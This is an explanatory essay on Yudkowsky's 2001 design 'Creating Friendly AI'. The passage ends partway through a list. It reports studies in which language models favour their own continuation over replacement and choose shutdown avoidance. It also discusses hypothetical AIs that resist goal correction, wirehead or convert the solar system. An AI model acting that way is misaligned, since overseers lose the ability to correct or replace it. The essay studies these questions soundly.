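# Creating Friendly AI (2001): Eliezer Yudkowsky's first full design for a benevolent AI

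## Where the document came from and what it set out to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI, 2001) is a near-book-length design for an artificial intelligence that improves itself far past human level and still acts for the good of humans. Most of it concerns the AI's goal system: what goals the AI would have, where they would come from, and how they could survive both the AI's changes to its own code and its programmers' mistakes. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a young non-profit, released it on 15 June 2001, together with a set of guidelines for AI projects.

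Yudkowsky was 21 when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He worked there as a research fellow. The institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

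### From section to book

Yudkowsky had not always thought that anyone needed to design benevolence into a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level. In February 1999, in *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999), he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that goals which designers chose arbitrarily would not last into the superhuman stage. A month later, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he treated humanity's survival as depending on whether the superintelligence had a use for it. He could imagine conditions under which "a suboptimal humanity" might survive, for example if killing everybody would scare other species off building superintelligences of their own.

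Yudkowsky's view changed in stages. In *Re: Goals* (14 September 2000), he still held that an AI needs no initial goals to get it running, because a goal system has a logic of its own. But over the previous two years he had come to think that programmers could give it default goals, which would take effect if there turned out to be no "meaning of life" for it to find. That November, in *Re: AI safeguards* (2000), he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier" about the whole issue, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption".

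Yudkowsky was confident that the new kind of AI was possible mainly because of his own example. In the September post, he reasoned that his abstract goal system matched the one he wanted to build, and that it had gone through the same revision without collapsing back. One human's introspection is thin evidence, and within months he was warning readers not to infer how AIs would behave from how humans do.

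The name "Friendly AI" dates from the same weeks. Yudkowsky is usually credited with coining it, and he was using the phrase, in lower case, by 5 September 2000. The thread he was posting in already had the subject line "Why would AI want to be friendly?", so the adjective may not have been his. His correspondent, Michael Lorrey, expected SIAI to work on control mechanisms that could put down a psychopathic superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) that nobody can put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", and that the goal should be to design an AI that "can be trusted to recover from any mistakes made by the programmers". CFAI is largely an attempt to explain how to design such an AI.

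Nine days after that reply, Yudkowsky decided to write a web page on the subject. He planned it as "a small subpaper" within his treatise on self-improving AI, which he had first posted, about half finished, as *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). On 18 April 2001 he announced the work in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) and circulated a version for comment. By then the subpaper was 740 kilobytes long, while the rest of the treatise was 360. He split the two into separate works a month later, and CFAI was 909 kilobytes by its launch in June.

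According to the version history at the back of the document, the text was 437 kilobytes on 21 March, when Yudkowsky had just finished the section on the goal systems of self-improving AIs. By 9 April it had grown to 744 kilobytes. He seems to have written most of the chapters after that section in under three weeks. Those chapters contain the document's most original proposals, on how an AI could regard its own goals as open to correction.

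### What counts as Friendly

Yudkowsky defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every AI at or above that level. It is based on external behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly and doesn't specify the mechanism, so a programmer need not copy the human instincts for friendship. Yudkowsky says that choosing the first option in alphabetical order would be an entirely acceptable decision system if it somehow produced stable Friendly behaviour.

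*Creating Friendly AI* deals mostly with the inside of the machine because, as far as anyone knows, a mind acts coherently only by modelling the world and the results of its actions. The definition covers minds far more intelligent than ours, so a solution may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would work for a while and then fail completely.

People disagree about which behaviours are Friendly. Yudkowsky tries to narrow the disagreement with the example of an invented planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue. Dexters want everyone to drive on the right, Sinisters on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there, without being told the answer beforehand.

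Yudkowsky concedes that he had to invent the example because he could think of no interesting issue that people argue entirely in such terms. More facts will not settle a dispute between parties who want different things, rather than merely believe different things. For those cases he sets a more ambitious standard. A perfect Friendly AI does the Friendly thing even if one programmer got it wrong, and a "truly perfect" one does so even if all of them did. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a much better philosophy, the truly perfect AI would redesign itself accordingly.

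### The AI that the design assumes

Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, one that understands and rewrites its own code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and at some point its progress would speed up sharply. He expected a "hard takeoff", in which the AI would go from that point to superintelligence in weeks or hours. It could soon have nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, which would give it nearly absolute physical power.

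Most readers in 2001 would have called this an extravagant forecast. Yudkowsky answers that caution means different things to a forecaster and to an engineer. For somebody estimating the revenue of a toll bridge, the conservative assumption is that half as many people as expected will drive across. For the engineer it is that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. CFAI takes the engineer's side throughout, and four of its contrasts show how far this goes:

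| Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help | The AI redesigns itself rapidly, with no human input |
| The AI takes months or years to pass the human level | It reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours |
| It must cooperate with humans to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

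The designer should also assume that the software will be buggy, that the AI could hide hostile thoughts if it tried, and that the programmers will make fundamental philosophical errors. Because an all-powerful AI would affect billions of lives and an AI that only runs the traffic would affect a few million, Yudkowsky calculates that a 0.1 per cent chance of the first deserves as much weight as the certainty of the second. He does not apply this calculation strictly, but he thinks the point is valid.

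Yudkowsky believed that a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome and that designers should prepare for one. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind Webmind, instead pictured an AI growing slowly within a human economy. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that overdesign made sense anyway. The case for overdesign is the stronger position because it can hold even if a forecast is wrong, as at least one was. In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), its short introduction to the subject, the institute professed a belief that true AI was possible in ten years, though it conceded that this was not a conservative belief, and no true AI had been built by 2011.

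The bridge comparison is weaker than it seems, however. A bridge that can carry tanks can carry a minivan because a minivan is a lighter load. It is less clear that an AI fit to hold absolute power is a stronger version of an AI fit to run traffic lights, since the two might go wrong in unrelated ways. Another problem, which Yudkowsky notes, is that an engineer can always make assumptions so conservative that the task becomes impossible. He doubts that any training would survive a takeoff if the AI taking off were stupid enough.

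### Supergoals and subgoals

The design rests on a distinction between subgoals, which have value only because the mind predicts that they will lead to something else, and supergoals, which have value in themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of a commuter who opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that makes money. If the commuter loses the keys, the plan changes from driving to taking the train, but the purpose of the journey stays the same. The supergoal is whatever the commuter ultimately wants the money for and wants for its own sake.

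CFAI uses a small calculation to show how value passes backwards along a chain of subgoals. Suppose that doing some action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94. The mind chooses A, and the difference, 14.81, is the value A can pass back to any step that leads to it. An event with an 83 per cent chance of bringing A about therefore has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's expected results loses some of its value and A falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the event's desirability to 8.35, although nothing about the event has changed. A mind with unlimited computing power could skip subgoals and rate each possible action directly by how much supergoal fulfilment it expects from that action.

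Subgoals change whenever the AI's beliefs about the world change. Supergoals don't automatically have this flexibility, and Yudkowsky warns that designers may have to build it in deliberately.

Yudkowsky once argued with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about an AI ordered to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. Minsky worried that it might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a case of a subgoal overriding a supergoal, and wrote Minsky off. But that diagnosis assumes that the AI's supergoal is Friendliness and that solving the conjecture is only a subgoal. If solving the conjecture *is* the supergoal, the AI has made no mistake by its own standards. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a fuller reply to the same scenario, using the Riemann hypothesis instead. It argues that the story horrifies people because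 they all know the behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood what they know might need no special safeguards. However, an AI could understand this and still not act on it.

### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divides Friendly AI into three problems. Friendship *content* is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is getting it to learn what is Friendly, and *structure* is getting it to want to learn. He holds that only structure is unique to Friendly AI.

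His reason is that the other two resemble work that AI researchers must do anyway. An AI has to acquire and correct skills, concepts and beliefs, and learning about Friendliness is more of the same. Acquisition may well be the harder problem in absolute terms, but an AI that cannot learn well is not intelligent enough to need Friendliness, so somebody will have solved acquisition by the time AI becomes dangerous. A more intelligent AI can also apply more intelligence to learning what is Friendly, but only if it wants to, and general progress in AI does not ensure that it wants to.

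Yudkowsky therefore considers lists of rules for an AI close to useless as a starting point. He takes programmer error as nearly certain, but a mistake in what they teach the AI is a small risk if the architecture is good enough for the AI to correct it. In principle, the programmers could have no formal theory of ethics and answer the AI's questions about hypothetical cases on gut instinct, while the AI generalised from the answers and asked for their reasons. He does not expect anyone to work that way, and says the AI would need strong initial ideas about what to absorb and what to ignore.

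The argument assumes that learning right and wrong is similar enough to learning facts that the same abilities work for both. Observations can expose a factual mistake, but it is harder to say what would expose a mistaken idea of Friendliness. CFAI's answer begins with external reference semantics, which treats the current supergoal as an uncertain hypothesis.

### Volition and the Sysop

Yudkowsky gives the design some content to start from, which he calls volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about them where they occur. It should also try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. On this view, death may be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die. The approach is attractive because it leaves many moral disputes to the individuals concerned. Yudkowsky offered it as a working model, and in 2004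 replaced this part of the theory with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

Yudkowsky saw problems with simply respecting volition. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, software citizens have absolute protection from interference without their consent, and one who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky reprints the passage with questions in the margins, asking how the system defines consent and whether the citizen foresaw the madness and authorised help in advance. The principle of respecting volition doesn't answer these questions, because they are about what volition is.

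The Sysop Scenario shows the same content at the largest scale. After the takeoff, the first Friendly superintelligence becomes, or builds, an operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing, harming or altering anybody else without permission would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. People would be free to do everything else. Each person alive could either stay on the old Earth or upload their mind to a computer and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

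Yudkowsky gives two arguments for having a single system, the Sysop, rather than one for each community. First, if many AIs reach superintelligence one after another, one of them will eventually be an aggressor, and it will consume everyone who is not already protected by a superintelligence. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Second, if a superintelligence's defences are impregnable, a ruler could torture trillions of victims behind them and nobody could intervene. Both are real difficulties for a world of many powers, but neither makes a single system safe, because everything then depends on the first AI being benevolent.

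Yudkowsky did not propose to program a Sysop. "It's a *prediction*, not a *decision*," he wrote in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* in December 2001. The scenario is subgoal content, which means that its desirability depends on its predicted results, and an AI that did not predict good results should reject it. If no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would have to leave humanity with several independent civilisations.

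Yudkowsky argues that people distrust concentrated power because they live among humans, and evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it. In his view, a mind without that history has no such tendency unless somebody puts it there. In March 2000 a correspondent objected that rule by an AI "Sysop" amounted to theocracy and would not be stable "from a monkey point of view". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), "How fortunate that the Sysop is not a monkey." He is more careful in *Creating Friendly AI*, where his conclusion that the AI should race for as much power as it can get is "strictly contingent" on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

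## A mind without human instincts and with one top goal

The claim that power corrupts only humans is one case of Yudkowsky's broader argument against anthropomorphic thinking, which he calls "the curse of futurists". He argues that retaliation, selfishness and self-serving belief are complex adaptations, which natural selection built up over many generations because they helped our ancestors reproduce. He also argues that complex adaptations do not appear in source code on their own, so an AI will lack all three unless somebody builds them in.

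Yudkowsky thinks it would be hopeless to keep a selfish mind in check once it could rewrite itself. If he is right that an AI without human instincts would not be selfish, its designer doesn't have to try and can concentrate on what to put into it.

### The punch in the nose

Suppose somebody punches a young AI in the nose. A human's adrenaline would surge and their hands would form fists before they had time to think. The AI registers an unexpected bad event, and may conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knows a little more about people, it works out that the fist would have followed it, so it needs to change the attacker's intention. It might ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer has explained that it shouldn't, it might politely ask the attacker to stop valuing the outcome in which it gets punched.

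Humans hit back by instinct, but an AI would need several more ideas before it did the same. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and a technophobe who removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that the loss will make it worse at predicting congestion. But its memory is only one of many things that help the traffic flow, and it has no reason to suspect that the attacker's target is the AI itself rather than the memory or the traffic. It would have to grasp that two parties can be opponents in life as they are in chess, and that people are slower to hit those who hit back. Then it would have to weigh that benefit against a crowd of onlookers shouting for its destruction.

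Yudkowsky disputes the usual view that an AI clever enough to see that retaliation is useful would give itself the instinct in order to save time. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so humans need to have their reactions ready in advance, whereas a processor with two billion ticks a second can work out the reason afresh each time. He guesses that an instinct would make the AI's response 0.01 per cent faster, or perhaps 1 per cent. But the AI would then retaliate even where doing so damaged whatever it was trying to achieve. Judged by the AI's current goals, the extra speed isn't worth that damage, even if the guess is off by a fair amount.

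He treats selfishness the same way. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so human goals revolve around an "I". An AI could care about the people around it without caring about itself. If asked about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" It would value its code only for being useful, as an owner values a computer.

To explain how self-serving beliefs evolved, Yudkowsky describes four equally competent people who want to lead a tribe. One admits to wanting the perks, one promises only to do as well as anybody else, and one wants the perks but lies, promising to do better than the rest. The fourth makes the same promise and sincerely, though wrongly, believes it. The tribe is good at spotting liars, so the fourth wins, and over time selection favours people who honestly overrate themselves. Yudkowsky argues that a mind without that history is as likely to slant its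 beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in its own favour, though he admits that this is not strictly true, because a malfunction is more likely to involve something inside the AI than a tadpole.

### What language models pick up from text

The argument suits an AI whose programmers write its goals. It suits language models less well, because they learn to predict enormous amounts of human text before further training turns them into assistants. Yudkowsky did not foresee that people would build AI this way. He did expect an AI to read the Internet and find "thousands, if not millions, of hints" that humans punch back, but he thought of this as information about humans. He acknowledged only in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from its memories of literature, and added that it might just as well burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving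 it any more.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for self-preserving behaviour. Because safety training teaches models to deny that they want to survive, the researchers tested them indirectly. They generated 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace an AI system with another that scores better on standard tests, by at most five percentage points on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a model that went by the evidence would give the same verdict in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and installing the new one when it was the new one.

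Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The biased models warned of switching costs and operational risks when they were the system in use, but dismissed them as negligible when they were the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues also tested six models on a variant in which the system in use was a known security risk, and the rates still ranged from 31 to 78 per cent.

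A high rate doesn't prove that a model is trying to survive, because a model that argued for whichever side the prompt put it on would also get a high rate. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues had the models compare two systems as outsiders. Models cast as the replacement mostly gave the same verdicts as the outsiders, so the bias came mainly from models cast as the system in use. But when the two systems were nearly equal, the outsiders often preferred to keep the old one too, and in about half of the scenarios the gap was under two points.

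Longer reasoning made the models less biased. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 69.8 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 per cent on its highest. If the models had worked out that survival would serve their goals, more thinking would probably have strengthened the effect. The drop looks more like thinking correcting a habit, although some of the models may simply have recognised the test. The lowest score may not reflect good judgement either, because when each model appeared under its real name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse results.

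Text is at least one source of such habits. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four small language models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, where the bad action offered advantages such as self-preservation, resources or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most of the text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about AIs that behave badly raised it to 51 per cent, and adding documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions the invented documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still cut the figure from 40 per cent to 6 per cent.

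The second premise therefore needs amending, because a system can pick up a disposition from its training text without anyone writing it in. Tice and colleagues varied what the models read about AIs, not what they read about people, so their experiment does not show that models inherit human selfishness itself. The models' choices also don't show whether anything like an instinct lies behind them. The evidence on outright resistance to shutdown is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a script was about to switch models off partway through a series of questions. Some models kept answering anyway, but most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

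Yudkowsky was right that a mind need not be selfish, and the wide variation between models supports him. But a designer who trains a model on human text cannot assume that it starts without human tendencies.

### One supergoal

Yudkowsky gives his blank-slate AI Friendliness as its only supergoal, a design he calls a cleanly Friendly goal system. Every other goal is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will serve Friendliness. For example, the AI pursues self-improvement because it predicts that a better AI will be more effective and, if still Friendly, will do more good. It would have no reason to improve itself if it did not expect the improved AI to do more good.

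Friendliness therefore has no competing goals to override. The AI finds a plan desirable only if it leads to Friendliness.

Programmers can undermine the single top goal by turning one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. For instance, they might want a young AI to spend more effort on improving itself than on helping people it could help now. They could quickly get this result by making self-improvement a second supergoal with more weight. Yudkowsky tells them to ask themselves why they want the AI to improve, and to give the AI that reason, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could help far more people later. The AI then has grounds to stop improving itself if that reason no longer holds.

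The links have to be causal because an AI that valued whatever it associated with its goal would behave foolishly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that wants a loud noise and is alone in a room during a thunderstorm, with a camera, a microphone and a monitor it can flash. It notices that flashes come before noises, and assigns an 80 per cent probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noises. If they do, it expects a flash to produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. If a noise is worth 100, flashing the monitor has an expected value of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76, minus only 1 for the act of flashing.

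The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Flashes cause noise in 80 of 100 possible worlds, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard one. That leaves 4 worlds in which flashes cause noise and 20 in which they don't, so the probability that flashes cause noise drops to 4 in 24, or about 17 per cent. Another try is still worthwhile. After a second silence the probability falls to about 1 per cent and the AI gives up, without needing anything like pain or frustration. An AI whose values spread by association would have come to value the flashes themselves and kept making them.

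Yudkowsky also claims that a clean system can do anything an associative one can, and that a well-designed clean system will never be more than 1 per cent slower. He offers these claims as a challenge to the reader and does not prove them.

### Taking the programmers' word

A young AI won't be able to see most of the links for itself, but the programmers can tell it about them. For example, they can tell it that curiosity leads to discoveries, and that discoveries make it more useful, before it has any experience of either. Yudkowsky calls such a statement a programmer affirmation, and the AI treats it as evidence, much as it treats what it sees through a camera.

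How far the AI should believe the statement depends on what it expects programmers to say. In his example, the AI starts out thinking that there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it does so in 10,000:

| What the programmer says | Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries | Worlds where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does | 9,000 | 9 |
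| It does not | 100 | 72,000 |
| Nothing | 900 | 17,991 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 |

When the programmer says that curiosity leads to discoveries, only the worlds in the first row remain possible. The statement is true in 9,000 of those 9,009 worlds, so the AI's confidence in it rises from 10 per cent to 99.90 per cent.

The AI can also learn from the programmers' silence. In this example, programmers speak up about a useful habit 91 per cent of the time and about a useless one 80 per cent of the time. If they say nothing about curiosity, the AI's confidence that it is useful falls from 10 per cent to just under 5.

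The rise to 99.90 per cent depends mostly on the 9 in the table, which counts the worlds where programmers wrongly praise a useless habit. If they mentioned a useful habit only half as often, in 4,500 worlds instead of 9,000, the AI's confidence would still reach 99.80 per cent. But if they praised a useless habit in 1 per cent of cases instead of 1 in 10,000, the 9 would become 900 and the confidence would drop to 91 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would drop to 50 per cent. Wrongly praising only 1 useless habit in 10,000 is a very high standard for human programmers. Yudkowsky says that he made up the numbers, though he chose the proportions deliberately.

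This is why affirmations must be honest. If programmers say they are 99 per cent certain when they are only 80 per cent certain, the AI will notice that one in five of these statements turns out wrong, and will start to read "99 per cent" as 80 per cent. Exaggeration then achieves nothing, and a lie casts doubt on everything else the programmers have said. Yudkowsky acknowledges a circularity here, since the AI trusts the programmers partly because they have told it that they are reliable. The AI can check their record on matters of fact, but affirmations about Friendliness are harder to check. If the AI began with the belief that affirmations are worthless, no amount of reassurance would help.

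Programmers can also make a subgoal as persistent as a drive by being honest about how rarely it succeeds. If they tell the AI, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity brings a huge benefit but only once in a thousand tries, the AI will need 8,483 failures in a row before its confidence in that claim falls to 1 per cent.

### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In Yudkowsky's version of Minsky's scenario, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone.

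Yudkowsky has two answers, depending on where the request sits in the goal system. In a cleanly Friendly AI, solving the problem is a subgoal of helping the person who asked, so killing that person defeats the purpose. The AI could do it only by mistake, through too little foresight or knowledge. A quick check can catch such mistakes. People know at once that dropping a refrigerator out of a window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and an AI could similarly think harder about any action that affects a large mass of matter. An AI able to convert the solar system should also be able to notice that people live there, and its programmers would have seen many smaller mistakes first.

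The other possibility is that somebody has made solving the hypothesis the AI's supergoal. Yudkowsky says this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want the proof for a reason, need somebody alive to report it to, and would not kill six billion people to get it. The AI learns none of this when they give it the goal without the reasons behind it.

The first answer, like his original reply to Minsky, holds only if the supergoal is right. Yudkowsky describes a nightmare case in which an innocent error wrecks the goal system, but nobody can see the damage until the AI is clever enough to hide it. The second answer assumes that programmers choose the supergoal and know what they have chosen. People who train a language model do not write its goals into it, so they could end up with the wrong supergoal without being stupid.

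### Convergent subgoals

Some subgoals are useful for almost any supergoal. An AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake will both do better with more knowledge and power. Yudkowsky calls these convergent subgoals and includes survival among them, though only as a means to the supergoal. A typical AI wants the future to contain something effective that shares its goals, and a newcomer from another star would serve as well as the AI itself. Some AIs will not try to survive at all, such as one whose goal is to shut itself down.

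Yudkowsky concludes that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". Most goal systems would favour destroying the solar system, but that gives the idea no "magical powers" in a system whose supergoal forbids it. He welcomes some convergent subgoals, such as curiosity and self-improvement, but wants designers to prevent others, such as converting human bodies into computers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a more alarming conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that advanced AIs of any design will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". In March 2008, in a talk later transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said it would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist being switched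 off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it would copy itself on to other machines and take resources regardless of whom it hurt.

The critique of anthropomorphism does not answer this argument, because the robot needs no human instincts to reason its way from an unselfish goal to selfish behaviour. But the two men disagree less than they seem to, since Omohundro describes what happens by default and Yudkowsky describes a system designed to prevent it. Yudkowsky's reassurance applies only to an AI with the right supergoal. For any other AI, he predicts much the same disaster as Omohundro, and he gives the convergence on destroying the solar system as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence is Friendly.

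Omohundro and Yudkowsky differ more seriously over whether an AI would let anyone change its goals. Omohundro argued that nearly every AI will protect its goals from change, because a future with different goals looks worse by its present standards. He allowed three exceptions, such as an AI that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers, but none covers an AI that accepts correction from its programmers. Yudkowsky lists protecting current supergoals among the convergent subgoals to avoid. A clean goal system alone does not prevent this subgoal, because if the programmers got Friendliness slightly wrong, the AI would judge every proposed correction by the wrong definition and reject it. The design can work only if the AI accepts that its own supergoal could be mistaken.

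## How the AI was meant to accept correction of its own goals

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them, and only two if it doesn't. The first future is better by its current goals, so it stops them. Its certainty is enough to make it resist correction, even without selfishness or a survival instinct.

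Subgoals don't cause this trouble, because the AI expects to drop them when its beliefs change. Yudkowsky wants supergoals to work the same way, so there must be something they can be wrong about.

### Three ways to aim at Friendliness

Yudkowsky tries to supply this with external reference semantics, which depends on what an AI means by "I am trying to achieve Friendliness". He interprets that statement in three ways.

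The AI might take its goal to be satisfying whatever its memory stores under the label "Friendliness". It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. This is wireheading, in which a system satisfies its internal indicator of success instead of the goal itself. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and scored their worth. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. Lenat solved the problem by locking part of the code against changes, but Yudkowsky thinks such a lock will hold only while an AI is young.

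Or the AI might be trying to bring about a future that fits a fixed description, such as one where it fulfills requests and doesn't violate anyone's wishes. It would gain nothing by editing its memory, because the resulting future would not fit that description. But it would reject its programmers' edits for the same reason.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to treat its goal as something outside itself, and its description of that goal as a best estimate. Beliefs about the sky work the same way, since nobody can turn the sky green by changing their mind about its colour. The AI would then treat what the programmers say about Friendliness as evidence about Friendliness, just as it treats their other statements as evidence about the world.

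If a future has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, Yudkowsky gives that future an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. This assumes that the two chances are independent and that a future is Friendly only if it fits the description and the description is correct. But a plan can turn out well even if the description behind it was wrong, so 81 per cent is a minimum. Yudkowsky also warns that using one figure for the whole description is a simplification, because the AI would be surer of some parts than of others.

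Doubt about whether its description of Friendliness is correct makes no difference to most of the AI's choices. If the AI is 90 per cent sure of the description, plans that fit it with 90 and 80 per cent probability drop to 81 and 72 per cent, and the first is still better. The doubt matters when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI can expect to choose better once it learns what it has got wrong, even though it doesn't yet know what that is. Yudkowsky supposes that if Friendliness might be either X or Y, an AI that asks has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly, against 50 per cent for one that doesn't, and this difference gives the AI a motive to accept correction.

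Yudkowsky uses a comic dialogue to show what could go wrong with a seemingly simpler design, in which the AI's goal is to keep its programmers satisfied with its goal system. A programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, the AI agrees that this would be foolish, since its real goal is his satisfaction, and offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction instead. When he protests that what matters is the things he is satisfied with, the AI answers that he will soon be satisfied with this plan too.

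### Learning the reasons behind the answers

The programmers can't answer every question, so the AI needs to know where their answers come from. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers tell a traffic AI, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. Then a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. If the AI treats their statements as unconnected facts, it has no basis for choosing that vehicle's speed. But it can infer that the programmers had a general rule in mind if it asks what produced the statements, and then send the vehicle at 40.

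Shaper/anchor semantics extends this to moral reasons. A shaper is anything that influences a moral judgement, from an explicit belief in equality to the habit of expecting a reason for unequal treatment. An anchor is a judgement whose reasons the programmers can't fully state, so the AI should look for those reasons.

Suppose a programmer argues that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much, because such people give 90 per cent of all mime performances. An AI that learned only this conclusion would have no way to correct it. If it also learned the reasoning, it could find that the claim about mime is false and drop the rule, while keeping the principle that unequal treatment needs a relevant difference. This takes a lot of intelligence, and Yudkowsky concedes that an AI's guesses about shapers might still be useless when a hard takeoff first becomes possible.

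### Code as evidence

The programmers might also have given the AI a bad method for working out their reasons. Causal validity semantics is meant to let the AI question that method, along with every line of its code.

In a seed AI, a line of code will last only if the AI sees a reason to keep it. The line's presence shows only that a programmer once thought it was a good idea. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who wants to give the AI a craving for ice cream. Writing the craving into the source code will work only if the AI would also adopt it after reading a message in which the programmer recommended it.

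Yudkowsky uses a typing error to explain how the AI could repair itself. The AI tries to type "friendly", but something changes the i to a q. Unless it has a reason to think "frqendly" is better, it corrects the error. It can treat its own history the same way. A goal in its memory came from a programmer's keystrokes, the keystrokes from an intention, and the intention from the programmer's values and beliefs. The AI looks for the point where something unintended affected this process, such as a bit flipped by radiation, a factual mistake, or a design that doesn't do what its designer expected. Then it works out what would have happened without the interference and rewrites itself to match.

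In a later version of the dialogue, the AI has causal validity semantics. It reasons that its goals should be what a sane version of the programmer wants. If he has changed his mind, he has probably learned something, so the AI agrees to revise its goals. But it apologises because it already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. An AI that accepts correction can still do great harm before the correction arrives, so in the final version Yudkowsky has it check with the programmer before acting.

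Causal validity is also meant to stop the AI from breaking with humanity altogether. Suppose it suspects that its programmers are lying or deluded about everything. They can't reassure it, because liars would offer the same reassurances. Yudkowsky answers with the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its causes. The AI got its purpose from humans, along with the standards it uses to judge them. If human moral thinking is worthless, the AI's is too, so it has no better purpose to pursue.

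The rule would make every value invalid, because there were no valid causes before there was life, and so nothing that came later could be valid either. Yudkowsky replies that a rule which abolishes all values also abolishes the reason for following it, but admits to being "still slightly shaky on this part". He has the AI use its values as a whole to judge each part, instead of looking for an ultimate foundation. This could expose a stray goal that conflicts with everything else. It is harder to see how it would expose bad values that fit together well, and his argument does need the AI to start out believing that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad.

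### How much agreement is enough

If this works, programming teams with different opinions should end up with the same AI. Yudkowsky wants the AI's values to rest on what nearly all humans share, not on its programmers' personalities. He argues that if you added up everyone's values, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, while the altruistic ones would reinforce each other like light in a laser. But people can also share a hatred of a minority, and adding up their values would reinforce that hatred too.

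He does not insist on complete agreement. For "sufficient" convergence, Yudkowsky sets three requirements:

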